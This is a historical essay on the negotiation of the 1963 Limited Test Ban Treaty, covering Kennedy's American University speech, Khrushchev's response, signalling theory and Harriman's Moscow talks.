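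The Soviet government also stopped jamming the Voice of America, the BBC and Deutsche Welle, and did not resume until the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Rimantas Pleikys, a former Lithuanian communications minister quoted by Ted Lipien of the Cold War Radio Museum, dates the change to 19 June. Pleikys considered it a propaganda move, but for five years it let Soviet citizens hear news that their government did not control. Even so, in October 1963 Dobrynin was still denouncing Radio Liberty, an American-backed station aimed at the Soviet Union, according to the Wilson Center's *Soviet Ambassador Dorynin on Radio Liberty* (1963).

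The most important response came on 2 July, when Khrushchev offered the three-environment ban in a speech in East Berlin. He blamed the West for the narrower terms, accusing it of obstructing a ban on all tests. He also claimed that the Soviet Union had proposed the same thing before and that Western governments had blocked it by demanding large-scale inspection of Soviet territory. The charge about inspection was partly true of Eisenhower's 1959 offer, but not of Kennedy and Macmillan's 1961 offer. This account let Khrushchev accept an American proposal as if it were his own. He linked the offer, ambiguously, to a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. According to W.Y.S., officials in Washington took a partial ban considerably more seriously after the speech.

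It is hard to say how much of the East Berlin offer was a response to Kennedy. Thompson and Rusk had apparently already spoken to Dobrynin about an atmospheric treaty, arguing that it would help keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. W.Y.S. also reports that Khrushchev mentioned a partial ban to Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, on about 14 June. If that date is right, Khrushchev was considering the idea within days of the American University speech, and perhaps before it. A Chinese delegation was due in Moscow on 5 July for talks that both sides expected to go badly, which gave Khrushchev another reason to want an agreement with Washington.

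Kennedy had also made his own message less clear by then. On 26 June, in West Berlin, he mocked people who said that "we can work with the Communists" and invited them to see the Wall. Khrushchev still made his offer six days later. Either he thought the American University speech was a better guide to Kennedy's intentions, or he wanted the treaty for reasons that did not depend on Kennedy's tone.

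On 26 July, the day after the treaty was initialled, Khrushchev told Harriman that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt", according to a telegram quoted by the U.S. Department of State. He had been less specific when the talks opened, welcoming the good intentions of Kennedy and Macmillan together and accidentally calling the president Eisenhower, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

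### Osgood's theory and Etzioni's test of it

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had already published a theory of how such a speech might work. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he argued that two hostile governments could wind down an arms race without first negotiating a treaty. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT.

One government begins by announcing that it intends to reduce tension. It then publicly announces a small step, invites the other side to respond in whatever way it likes, and carries out the step whether or not the other side has promised anything. It keeps taking steps for a while even if the first responses are disappointing. If the other side responds well, the next step can be larger. Throughout, the government keeps enough weapons to retaliate, so that a mistake about the other side's intentions is not fatal.

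Osgood insisted on a series of steps because a government that expects hostility will explain away a single friendly act as a trick or a sign of weakness. This is harder to do with the fifth or sixth act, especially if the other side announced each one in advance and then carried it out.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967, reprinted 1970), treated the months after the speech as a trial of this theory. He did not claim to know whether Kennedy or his advisers had the theory in mind, but he thought the speech supplied the general announcement that Osgood called for and that the promise on testing was the first step. By his account, the Soviet government responded by printing the speech, dropping its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen and announcing that it would stop making strategic bombers. The Americans stopped opposing full status for Hungary's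 delegation at the United Nations. The hotline, the test ban and an American sale of wheat followed.

Etzioni recognised that most of these gestures required little sacrifice and that neither government gave up anything it could not take back. He thought they had a large psychological effect. By the autumn the exchange was slowing. He put this down partly to its success, since the public had begun to expect too much and the West German government objected more and more bitterly. The coming presidential election also made the administration reluctant to go further.

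The sequence fits Osgood's theory well, but it is a weak test because several of the moves began before the speech that supposedly prompted them. Moscow had already agreed to the idea of the hotline and to the envoys' visit. A better test would need cases where one side took a first step and the other had no separate reason to respond, and in 1963 Khrushchev had several such reasons. The test would also have to include failures, such as the 1961 Western offer of a ban on atmospheric tests, which was at least as generous as the promise of June 1963 and got nothing in return.

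### What makes a signal believable

Economists and political scientists address the same problem with the idea of a costly signal, an action that shows intent because a government without that intent would not take it. A friendly speech usually fails this test, since a government that only wants to look peaceful would give it as readily as one that wants a treaty. Destroying missiles comes closer to passing, because a government interested only in appearances would rather keep them.

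Suppose Khrushchev thinks there is a probability *p* that Kennedy sincerely wants a treaty. A sincere president would make the promise with probability *a*, and an insincere one with probability *b*. After hearing the promise, Khrushchev should revise his estimate to *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). With invented figures of 30 percent for *p* and 90 percent for *a*, the new estimate is only 39 percent if *b* is 60 percent, but 79 percent if *b* is 10 percent. If both kinds of president are equally likely to make the promise, hearing it should not change Khrushchev's estimate, however warmly they word it.

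In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can sink costs at once, as when it mobilises troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break later. Kennedy's promise could only be a signal of the second kind, because he gave up nothing when he made it on 10 June.

This theory is in tension with Osgood's. He wanted the first steps to be small and safe so that a cautious government could take them, but an insincere government can easily take a safe step too. Osgood proposed to solve this by repeating the steps and making them gradually larger. Kennedy's speech contained only the first step, and Khrushchev had to judge it without knowing whether others would follow.

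### A promise with a year's grace

The promise looks like an even smaller concession in light of the memorandum of 21 August. W.Y.S. wrote that Kennedy made it partly because Washington expected the Soviet Union to begin another series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964. On this account, Kennedy gave up nothing for about a year. If the Soviet Union tested first, it would take the blame, and the United States would be freed from its promise at about the time it was ready to test. If the Soviet Union held back, the United States would have time to catch up on its preparations.

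W.Y.S. was working for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and most of the Chiefs disliked test bans. He wrote after the event and cited no document for this point. He also said "in part", so he did not rule out the motive Kennedy gave in public. But his claim is plausible, because the meeting of 18 June shows that the government was still preparing for atmospheric tests, and a Pentagon officer was well placed to know when the preparations would be finished.

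Khrushchev may well have guessed this. An American test series in the Pacific needed ships, aircraft and an island base, and preparations on that scale are hard to hide. If he knew that no series was imminent, he would have expected even an insincere president to make the promise. In the formula, *b* would then be high and his estimate would change little.

The promise would have become harder to keep with time. From the summer of 1964, in the middle of an election campaign, Kennedy would have had to either hold back tests that his military wanted and was ready to carry out, or publicly break a promise that governments and newspapers had praised. But that choice was a year away, and a single Soviet or French test would have spared him from it.

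The promise could also be useful even if Kennedy gave up little by making it, because such statements still convey information when both sides want the same outcome and need to agree on how to reach it. He announced that the envoys would seek a comprehensive ban, but in the same passage he offered immediate restraint in atmospheric testing, without asking for inspectors. This pointed to an atmospheric ban without inspectors as the easiest agreement to reach. It was more a reminder than news, however, because Washington had first offered such a ban in 1961.

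If the memorandum is right about the two test programmes, the Soviet Union gave up more than the United States by not testing that summer. The Soviet Union could have tested in the atmosphere within months, whereas the United States held back from tests it was not yet able to conduct. Washington might therefore have learned more from Soviet restraint than Moscow learned from Kennedy's promise. But the Americans may also have been wrong about the coming Soviet series. In any case, neither side fully trusted the other's restraint. On 21 June Kennedy wrote to Macmillan about a second suspicious event near Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Macmillan's reply the next day dealt partly with how to limit the damage if the news leaked.

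### The risk at home

Kennedy had more to lose in Washington. Cousins recalled that letters to Congress had at one time run 15 to 1 against a test ban. Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb, was campaigning on television against a ban, and Senator Thomas Dodd was opposing it in speeches. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Kennedy faced re-election the following year. By asking Americans to think better of the Soviet Union, he gave his opponents words they could quote against him if Moscow cheated or the talks collapsed. If he had only wanted credit for trying, he could have announced the talks without making that appeal.

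Fear of military opposition continued into the negotiations. In a conversation transcribed by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, one speaker worried that the Joint Chiefs might meet and oppose even an atmospheric ban, and that their view might leak while Harriman was in Moscow. If that happened, he said, "we would be in a terrible shape".

The speech turned out to be less risky than it looked. It drew little response in the United States, according to American University's *60th Anniversary of Kennedy Commencement Speech*. Cousins recalled that the letters to Congress later became almost evenly split. He also remembered the treaty as having "just squeaked through" the Senate, but it passed with 14 votes to spare. The speech's value as a signal depends on how risky it seemed in June, before anyone knew how the public or the Senate would react.

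The speech also brought rewards abroad that might have tempted an insincere president. Murrow told Kennedy that Indian newspapers called it a triumph of statesmanship and that two leading Cairo papers had printed optimistic editorials. Most of the French press cynically attributed the speech to Kennedy's and Macmillan's political difficulties at home. Khrushchev could have read it the same way, but he knew from Kennedy's letters that the president was under pressure at home, and he felt similar pressure himself. He had complained to Cousins that his generals kept using horror stories about American weapons to ask for money. When Cousins repeated this in Washington, Kennedy said his own generals told him the same thing.

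Khrushchev's remarks to Harriman on 26 July suggest that he did think about how the speech would affect Kennedy's standing at home. He hoped that Kennedy "would consolidate his position on basis that speech", and predicted that it would benefit the president personally as well as the United States. His government had just concluded a treaty with Harriman, so he had good reason to be generous. Still, he treated the speech as a position that Kennedy would have to defend against other Americans, which was the main burden it placed on him.

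## Harriman's delegation and the officials who instructed it

By 13 June, three days after the speech, Washington had settled on Averell Harriman as its special envoy to Moscow. Officials had given "some thought" to sending John McCloy, according to the W.Y.S. memorandum in the Office of the Historian's collection. Kennedy still had to decide who would read Harriman's reports and how long to withhold them from veto holders, the people whose refusal could stop a treaty. The most important of these outside the Senate were the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

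### Why Harriman went

W.Y.S. gives no reason for the choice, but the two men had different strengths. McCloy had advised Kennedy on disarmament in 1961. Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* calls him an elder statesman with credentials in both parties, which would have helped with Republican senators. Harriman, a former Democratic governor of New York, would have been less help with them, but he knew Moscow far better. He had been ambassador there from 1943 to 1946 and had taken a message on Laos there as recently as April. Macmillan and Thompson had both suggested him in the spring. McCloy stayed in Washington, where he joined a White House conference on the talks on 23 July.

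Harriman could joke with Khrushchev. At the first meeting, on 15 July, he said he assumed that Khrushchev and Hailsham had settled everything in their long talk that morning, and asked where to sign. He and Khrushchev also talked about Eisenhower's visit to Moscow in 1945, when Harriman was ambassador. Macmillan thought this familiarity worth using. Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1963) reports that the two men met in London on 12 July and agreed that Harriman should raise the sensitive subject of China with Khrushchev alone. Macmillan volunteered that Laos and Cuba would also go better without Hailsham. The familiarity did not help much on China, because Khrushchev would not give his views.

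Harriman was not enthusiastic about the test ban. On 13 June he told colleagues that he had always considered it "merely a star on the stage of events", and he was not optimistic about the trip. Khrushchev then made his offer in East Berlin. Kaysen remembered that by the time Harriman landed in Moscow, he was telling reporters that he would stay two weeks and get a treaty.

As an Under Secretary of State, Harriman worked for Rusk, but he could speak to the president directly. Kaysen recalled that, besides the larger meetings, there were several discussions among Kennedy, Bundy, Harriman and himself, in which Kennedy told Harriman to get a treaty and not to haggle about numbers. Kaysen was speaking more than 20 years later and said he was giving the spirit of the conversation, not the words. Still, an envoy who had heard this from the president himself would know better than most negotiators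 which points he could give up.

### Who sat at the table

Nine people left Washington with Harriman on 11 July, and Ambassador Kohler joined them in Moscow. Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that only six of them sat with him at the meeting on 17 July.

| Member | Post | Field | Present on 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foy Kohler | Ambassador in Moscow | Soviet affairs | Yes |
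| Carl Kaysen | Bundy's deputy | White House policy | Yes |
| Adrian Fisher | Deputy director, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Treaty drafting, relations with Congress | Yes |
| John McNaughton | Civilian official, Defense Department | Treaty drafting | Yes |
| Franklin Long | Head of the same agency's science bureau | Science | Yes |
| Alexander Akalovsky | Official of the same agency | Interpreting | Yes |
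| William Tyler | Assistant Secretary of State | European affairs | No |
| Frank Cash | State Department officer | West Germany | No |
| Neville Nordness | Official of the same agency | Press and public affairs | No |
| Frank Press | Consultant, from the California Institute of Technology | Seismology | No |

Akalovsky had interpreted for Kennedy at the Vienna summit, according to ADST's diplomatic oral histories. Cash's presence reflects how much the Americans expected to hear about the non-aggression pact, which worried the West German government.

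Press had come in case the talks turned to underground tests. He had many friends among Soviet geophysicists, and Kaysen recalled that he began telephoning them once the delegation had rested. All were out of town or unavailable. Press told Harriman that there would be no comprehensive treaty and that he might as well go home. Press left after two days.

The delegation included no one from the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, or the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the weapons. McNaughton came from the Pentagon, but he worked for its civilian head, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who supported even a comprehensive ban.

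Twenty-four people attended the talks on 17 July, too many for an intimate conversation between envoys, although accounts of the mission tend to stress how small it was. Gromyko brought ten advisers, including Tsarapkin and Valerian Zorin, who had both argued with Western delegates at Geneva. Harriman brought only six. Hailsham brought five: Ambassador Trevelyan, the scientist Solly Zuckerman, Duncan Wilson of the Foreign Office, and two officials named Darwin and Wheeler.

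London had expected Harriman to bring only a few people and "was stunned by the power" of his team, Wilson told an American friend, Barnett, on 28 July. According to *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30*, Wilson complained that the Americans appeared to have spent a full month preparing, whereas Hailsham had arrived with "hardly more than a couple of hours of briefing" and his delegation had struggled to make up for his amateurism. Wilson praised Fisher and McNaughton as experienced draftsmen and said the British had nobody to match Kaysen, with his position in the White House. He called Harriman the great man of the meeting, though he thought Gromyko was the most professional negotiator.

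The list of members supports Wilson's view, though he was talking to an American during a weekend in the country and may have flattered the American team. Harriman had people who could write treaty language on the spot, and one who could telephone Bundy. Hailsham's lack of preparation did less harm than it might have, because he had instructions to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed on a three-environment ban.

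### From the June meetings to the written instructions

At the meeting on 13 June, officials from several agencies considered what Harriman might discuss: a comprehensive ban, a partial ban, a non-aggression pact and an agreement not to spread nuclear weapons. General Wheeler, who was unrelated to Hailsham's adviser, represented the Joint Chiefs. The group spent the most time on the agreement not to spread nuclear weapons, which the Defense Department preferred. W.Y.S. reports that one Pentagon official liked it as a way to move the government away from the comprehensive ban. Thompson raised the partial ban, and several officials doubted that it would do anything to stop the spread of weapons.

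Kennedy met his advisers in the Cabinet Room for 40 minutes on 21 June, according to *Office Diary* (Seaborg, 1963). Glenn Seaborg chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and had spent that morning discussing the atmospheric tests proposed for 1964. He lists 16 people at the meeting with Kennedy, none of them from the Joint Chiefs. Kennedy asked whether Washington and London had an agreed paper on inspections. McNamara replied that the American agencies had not agreed on one among themselves, even on what the Soviet Union could gain from secret underground tests. He promised position papers by the middle of the following week. Harriman said that the test ban was a major political problem for Khrushchev, so one of Harriman's own objectives should be to find out what that problem was.

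The missing paper mattered much less after 2 July, when Khrushchev offered a treaty that left out underground tests. Kennedy held two meetings the next day. The Miller Center's *Meetings* (1963) lists Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as attending the second, and much of the discussion dealt with how the mission would affect relations with West Germany, France and Britain. The Committee of Principals, the senior officials responsible for arms control, met on 8 July, and the National Security Council discussed the trip on 9 July. The military therefore had some say in the preparations, and Kennedy's circle narrowed only once the talks began.

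Harriman's written instructions are dated 10 July. According to the State Department's summary, Kennedy told him to try for the most comprehensive treaty possible and, since he probably would not get it, to seek a ban in three environments. Kennedy also told him to stress the treaty's connection with the spread of nuclear weapons and to sound out Soviet intentions on nuclear-free zones and weapons in orbit. Because the instructions included an acceptable fallback, Harriman did not need to consult Washington when Khrushchev ruled out inspections on the first day.

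He also had a text for the second choice. Goodby and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, had drafted most of it in the summer of 1962, and Goodby told ADST that it went through five versions with the British before the Defense Department saw it. Goodby's agency then cleared it with the rest of the government. He remembered little trouble from the Pentagon and thought this was because Kennedy had told its officials to cooperate. The Joint Chiefs supported the limited draft at that time. They may have found it easy to support because, by Goodby's account, hardly anyone expected Moscow to accept it.

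The delegation stopped in London on 12 July. Hailsham raised questions about the 1962 draft, but Harriman insisted on using it. Macmillan agreed to tell Hailsham to support the American position on any point of disagreement. The British government could have held up a treaty by withholding its consent, but Macmillan gave up that power three days before the talks opened.

### How a question reached Kennedy

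Harriman's delegation sent long reports to Washington, usually on the day of a meeting. The 17 July telegram is 12 pages long and records the conversation almost remark by remark, so its readers could judge Gromyko's arguments for themselves. The cables carried the codeword "Ban" so that the State Department's message centre would restrict their distribution.

Minutes of three conferences with Kennedy show who worked on the replies. Rusk, Ball, Thompson, Foster, Bundy and Bromley Smith, who took the notes, attended all three. CIA director John McCone attended on 23 July with McCloy and Sorensen. McNamara, Edward Murrow of the Information Agency and two more State Department officials, Alexis Johnson and Benjamin Read, attended on the 24th. Including Kennedy, 14 people took part over a week. Others may have seen individual cables, but no member of the Joint Chiefs or the Atomic Energy Commission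 attended any of the conferences.

On 18 July, the day after the meeting with Gromyko, Kennedy's advisers went through Harriman's reports and requests for instructions before the president arrived. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records someone remarking that the delegation had "pact fever" and needed slowing down. Kennedy then joined them to compare three versions of the clause on withdrawing from the treaty. The group revised the instructions in several places, making them more positive about trade with the Soviet Union and telling Harriman not to agree to a summit without asking first. Kennedy also authorised, and McNamara later approved, a sentence about the next American military budget.

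Kennedy and Macmillan had promised Khrushchev envoys who could speak for them, but Harriman's authority was fairly limited. Officials in Washington sometimes wanted him to go more slowly. Bundy argued on 18 July that the Soviet government wanted a treaty, so it would accept American wording if the Americans waited. On 23 July Kennedy approved a telegram telling Harriman to insist on the American wording about the non-aggression pact in the closing communiqué. Harriman had wanted to compromise, because Gromyko had stopped making the test ban depend on the pact.

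The best record of the whole process of instructing Harriman concerns a phrase in the treaty, "any other nuclear explosion". Ball feared that opponents would read it as forbidding the use of nuclear weapons in war. At the conference on the afternoon of 23 July, Rusk and Sorensen thought this too far-fetched to mention to the Russians, but Ball and the others wanted to deal with it. Rusk drafted a telegram asking Harriman to raise the point, four colleagues cleared it and Read approved it. Kennedy saw the text after the meeting and asked for an added sentence allowing Harriman to stay silent if raising the point would seriously complicate his task. This account comes from the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* and its notes.

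Harriman's delegation used that permission. While Kennedy and his advisers were discussing the phrase again on 24 July, Kaysen telephoned Bundy from Moscow to say that the Americans and British had talked it over and thought the cure was worse than the disease. The negotiators were in session, and the Americans had asked for a delay until they received instructions. Kennedy concluded that people in Washington took the matter more seriously than people in Moscow did. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* for that day, he suggested that Harriman leave it out of the communiqué and mention it to Khrushchev in conversation, so that Rusk could tell senators that the two governments had discussed it.

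The delegation could therefore get an answer in about a day by cable, and much sooner by telephone. The time difference helped. The conference on 23 July began at 5.15 p.m. in Washington, after midnight in Moscow, so a reply sent that evening could reach the delegation by the time it started work. With Harriman in Moscow, Kennedy could settle the wording of a clause in less time than it had taken to deliver the joint letter of April.

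### Keeping the Chiefs at a distance

The same minutes show Kennedy's advisers deciding to leave the Joint Chiefs out. On 18 July someone suggested a meeting of the Committee of Principals with the Chiefs, but the group did not approve it. Kennedy asked instead for a list of the treaty's military disadvantages so that he could answer objections.

Three days later six officials met at the State Department to discuss Congress. McNamara proposed a paper on the pros and cons of a test ban, to establish whether it was in the interest of the United States. McCone, who recorded the exchange in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), objected that the time for that decision had passed. He argued that a reappraisal would leak and make officials look as though they were only now checking the merits of a policy they had publicly endorsed. He expected the Chiefs to protest whatever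 happened. McNamara withdrew the idea, and the group decided to prepare a paper with only the arguments in favour.

McCone's advice made political sense, but following it meant that four days before the initialling, the government declined to put in writing whether the treaty was a good idea. This also departed from its procedure in 1962, when the limited draft went through the agencies in the ordinary way.

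The Chiefs had meanwhile changed their minds. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes them telling the administration in April 1963 that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could achieve or keep American superiority in nuclear weapons technology. In July, according to Goodby, the heads of the individual services declared that the limited treaty was not in the national interest. On 16 July, the second day of the talks, McNamara received a paper with the Chiefs' views on Khrushchev's offer, so Kennedy's circle knew roughly what they would say.

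On 18 July Kennedy agreed to see John Pastore and telephone Clinton Anderson, two senators with a special interest in atomic energy, to keep them from opposing the treaty before it was finished. Anderson told McCone on the 21st that he supported it and that Henry Jackson, Stuart Symington and Richard Russell would too. But at dinner that evening Jackson refused to commit himself. He was angry with McNamara about a fighter aircraft contract, and McCone thought this alone might turn him against a test ban.

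The Senate also affected the bargaining. On 17 July Harriman told Gromyko that leaving out certain clauses would make it harder to get a two-thirds vote. A telegram from Washington then suggested that he try to save part of a provision on peaceful explosions to win support in Congress, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Senators took no part in the talks, but Harriman could use their veto as a reason for Gromyko to give way. He could not have used the Chiefs' objections this way, because many of those were objections to any treaty at all.

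### The safeguards and the Senate vote

Two days after the initialling, Taylor sent Rusk a list of political questions that the Chiefs wanted answered before the congressional hearings. On 30 July Harriman reported to a group of senior officials, who all agreed that the Senate committees would need to hear the military's views. With Taylor away, they decided to wait for the Chiefs' formal paper, due on 14 August, according to the State Department's *Summary Record of NSC Standing Group Meeting No. 11, July 30*. The Americans had already committed themselves to a text without a formal judgement from their senior military advisers on the finished treaty.

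Rusk and Harriman met the Chiefs to reassure them that the treaty did not forbid the use of nuclear weapons in war and still allowed underground experiments with peaceful explosions. In Moscow, Harriman's delegation had taken a few hours to decide not to raise the question of wartime use with Gromyko on 24 July.

In their statement of 12 August the Chiefs noted several concerns but supported ratification, according to the State Department's *August 1963*. Burr and Montford write that they gave this support on condition that the White House met their terms on testing and on monitoring the treaty. The Chiefs asked for four safeguards:

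- an extensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- strong weapons laboratories
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly
- better means of detecting violations by other countries

The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing more powerful underground tests that same month.

Senate committees held hearings on the treaty in August. Edward Teller and the Republican right attacked it, while Kennedy courted doubtful Republicans and treated it as a bipartisan matter. Burr and Montford think the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have doomed the treaty by testifying against it. The Chiefs supported it, and the Senate gave its consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

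The treaty's limited scope also helped. Rusk had noticed on 24 July that several senators felt let down because they had been preparing to fight a comprehensive ban. Their best arguments, which were about inspecting underground tests, no longer applied.

### Time saved and time moved

The Chiefs issued their statement 18 days after the initialling, and the Senate voted 61 days after it. The initialling came 101 days after the April letter, and the treaty entered into force on 10 October, 178 days after the letter. Most of the bargaining among Americans therefore took place outside the ten days in Moscow.

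But not all of those later weeks count against Kennedy's method. The Senate votes on a treaty after the government has signed it, so hearings would have taken up much of August and September even if Taylor had been in Harriman's delegation. The Chiefs reached their position while the administration was already preparing its case for the Senate, so waiting for them probably added little time.

Keeping the Chiefs out until August also changed what they could ask for. In July they could have demanded changes to the text, and Harriman would have had to take each one to Gromyko. By August they could either oppose a signed treaty or ask Kennedy for things he could grant without Soviet consent, such as money and underground tests. The delay almost certainly saved Kennedy some time, though nobody can say how much. It was also a considerable risk, because a refusal by the Chiefs in August would have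 embarrassed him far more than one in June.

The safeguards Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs weakened the treaty's restraint on the arms race. He might have had to promise them whenever he consulted the Chiefs, but by August he badly needed their support. The first safeguard committed the United States to continued underground testing, which Burr and Montford observe became routine under the treaty.

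It may also have broken an informal understanding with Moscow. W.Y.S. had seen one record in which Thompson had already told the Soviet side that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless the Soviet Union overdid its own. In another record, this was only something Washington could offer. He could not tell which was right. W.Y.S. thought that if Thompson had told them this, Soviet officials must have regarded the safeguards "as a low blow".

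## The ten days of negotiation in Moscow

The American and British delegations met in London on 12 July, three days before the talks opened, to agree on what they would ask for. They decided to discuss a comprehensive treaty at least long enough to show that they still preferred one, and to arrange technical talks on inspection if the Soviet side was at all responsive. In Moscow they would take up the test ban first, an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons second and the non-aggression pact last. Macmillan agreed with Harriman in private that they should conclude the test ban on its own if they could, though he would press for a summit if there was no other way to get a treaty.

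Hailsham wanted to look for a size above which underground explosions would be easy to identify, which might have let a treaty cover the larger underground tests. Harriman was sceptical in *Telegram 233 from London, July 12*, and described Hailsham's positions that day as "erratic and subject to correction from staff".

### Khrushchev's meeting with the envoys

Khrushchev met both delegations in his Kremlin office from 3.00 to 6.20 p.m. on 15 July. He named four subjects for agreement: the test ban, the non-aggression pact, disarmament and a German peace treaty. He joked that they might settle all four before dinner, and Gromyko worked out that this allowed an hour for each.

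Khrushchev then withdrew his offer of inspections, although he would still accept the black boxes. Harriman passed on Kennedy's assurance that inspectors would not spy. According to the Office of the Historian's text of the cable, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat. Khrushchev answered that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. Hailsham and Harriman both proposed that scientists from the three countries at least meet to compare detection methods, but Khrushchev saw no point in this if the treaty left out underground tests.

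Khrushchev handed over a short treaty on the three environments and a draft non-aggression pact, and Harriman produced the longer Western text of August 1962. The Soviet test ban draft named France, which was not represented at the talks. Hailsham did not see how he could secure French agreement, and Harriman asked whether the reference could be dropped. Khrushchev said it evidently could. He said he had included it to draw attention to the problem and would sign without France, but he reserved the right to return to the subject if the French kept testing.

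By the end of the meeting, the three governments had agreed on which tests to ban, on doing without inspectors and on starting with three parties. Khrushchev left the wording to Gromyko and said the final text could take the best parts of both drafts. When Hailsham asked who would deal with political rather than legal questions, Khrushchev told him to try Gromyko first and to bring back anything left unresolved.

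The role of the non-aggression pact was less clear. Khrushchev argued for it at length but did not make the test ban depend on it. In a cable that evening, quoted by the U.S. Department of State, Harriman wrote that Khrushchev seemed ready to go ahead without the pact. For the following week, however, Gromyko acted as though the test ban did depend on it.

Much of the meeting, which lasted three hours and twenty minutes, had little to do with any treaty. Khrushchev compared the fertiliser used per hectare in four countries and accused Ambassador Kohler, who was present, of having persuaded Washington to stop West German sales of pipe to the Soviet Union. The decisions on testing took only a small part of the afternoon because both sides had come ready to make them.

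### The sessions with Gromyko

Gromyko held his first session with the delegations on 16 July, with 24 people attending. Harriman's cable about it is dated 17 July. Gromyko went through the Western draft and accepted much of it at once, including the ban on underground explosions that spread debris abroad, the promise not to help other countries test, and the requirement of ratification. He rejected the provisions on explosions for peaceful purposes and on withdrawal from the treaty.

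The principals then set up a drafting committee. Tsarapkin led six Soviet members. Fisher, McNaughton and Akalovsky attended for the Americans and Darwin for the British, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. At its first meeting, on the morning of 17 July, the committee agreed on all of Article I, the central ban, except a cross-reference to peaceful explosions. It moved quickly because Khrushchev and the envoys had already decided what the article should prohibit.

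| Date | Main development |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Gromyko accepts much of the Western draft but rejects clauses on peaceful explosions and withdrawal |
| 17 July | The drafting committee writes most of Article I; Harriman offers to trade one disputed clause for the other |
| 18 July | Gromyko offers a withdrawal clause and asks for simultaneous signature of the non-aggression pact |
| 19 July | Harriman and Gromyko deadlock over the permitted reasons for withdrawal |
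| 20 July | The delegations work on wording |
| 22 July | They settle the withdrawal clause, the reference to underground tests and the rule for amendments |
| 23 July | Gromyko stops linking the treaty to the pact |
| 24 July | Gromyko objects to accession by the Chinese government on Taiwan |
| 25 July | Harriman and Gromyko reach an oral understanding on accession, and the envoys initial the treaty |

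### Peaceful explosions and the right to withdraw

American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. The Western draft would have allowed such explosions in any environment if all three original parties consented, and it also left room for a second, more complicated procedure. Gromyko objected that the treaty already had one large exception, for underground tests, and that another would make it look weak to the public. He said countries could still carry out peaceful explosions underground. Hailsham replied that a big engineering project would release debris into the air, so the exception for underground explosions would not cover it.

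Harriman wanted a withdrawal clause that would let the United States resume testing if China tested. Gromyko preferred to say nothing about withdrawal, since any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway and he thought advertising the possibility would weaken the agreement. Hailsham admitted that it was hard to talk about divorce while entering a marriage. But Khrushchev had a reservation about France and the Americans had one about China, so he said it was better to write down the circumstances for withdrawal than to leave them to surprise. He also said in front of Gromyko that he would rather have a treaty without the clause than no treaty. Harriman, who was trying to present the clause as indispensable, cannot have welcomed this.

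Harriman had already thought of giving up the provision on peaceful explosions in return for a withdrawal clause, and Washington had approved the idea on 16 July. He tried to save part of the provision but failed. At the session on the 17th he renamed the withdrawal article a "duration clause" and offered wording that began with the hope that the treaty would last indefinitely. Gromyko asked whether the Senate might really object to a treaty without the clause. Harriman replied that this was an understatement and that approval might be impossible. He reported to the State Department that day that Gromyko appeared to accept the trade.

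On 18 July Gromyko presented a Soviet clause allowing a party to withdraw because of "extraordinary circumstances". The next day Harriman answered, on instructions, that the phrase might mean almost anything. Washington wanted the clause to refer to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments, with a time limit so that nobody could cite an explosion from the distant past. Gromyko objected that this wording pointed a finger at a possible violator. Harriman said that the explosion could be the work of a country outside the treaty and offered to drop the word "prohibited", but Gromyko did not change his position. He complained about being told to accept a position or have no agreement. The State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19* records that Harriman "intimated issue might be breaking point".

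Officials in Washington relayed Harriman's report to Hyannis Port, where Kennedy had a family house, and sent Harriman guidance that Foster had drafted and Rusk had cleared. They told him to "sit tight", as the U.S. Department of State records, because the Soviet version would let any party leave on 90 days' notice for any reason. They also suggested that the lawyers, Fisher and McNaughton, calm things down with a leisurely discussion of treaty law. The lawyers could argue that a state always has the power to break a treaty when its supreme interests are in danger, but has a right to leave only if another party has violated the treaty, international law recognises an exception or the text provides for withdrawal. A withdrawal clause would therefore protect the dignity of treaties, which was Gromyko's concern.

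The compromise came between 19 and 22 July, most likely on Saturday the 20th. The State Department's *July 1963* describes that day's session as "resolving the finer points of acceptable language". By Monday the Soviet text tied the extraordinary circumstances to the "contents" of the treaty without mentioning explosions. Harriman then proposed keeping the Russian wording and changing its English translation from "contents" to "subject matter" and from "circumstances" to "events", and Gromyko agreed.

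The agreed wording was closer to the Soviet position than Harriman's language on the 19th had suggested it would be. Each party decides for itself whether an event has endangered its supreme interests, and the event need not be a nuclear explosion. The Americans did get wording that tied such events to the subject of the treaty, which they could show to senators. Gromyko had told Hailsham on the 19th that broader wording would cover nuclear explosions and that everyone would understand this, so the two sides may have disagreed less about the meaning than about how openly to state it.

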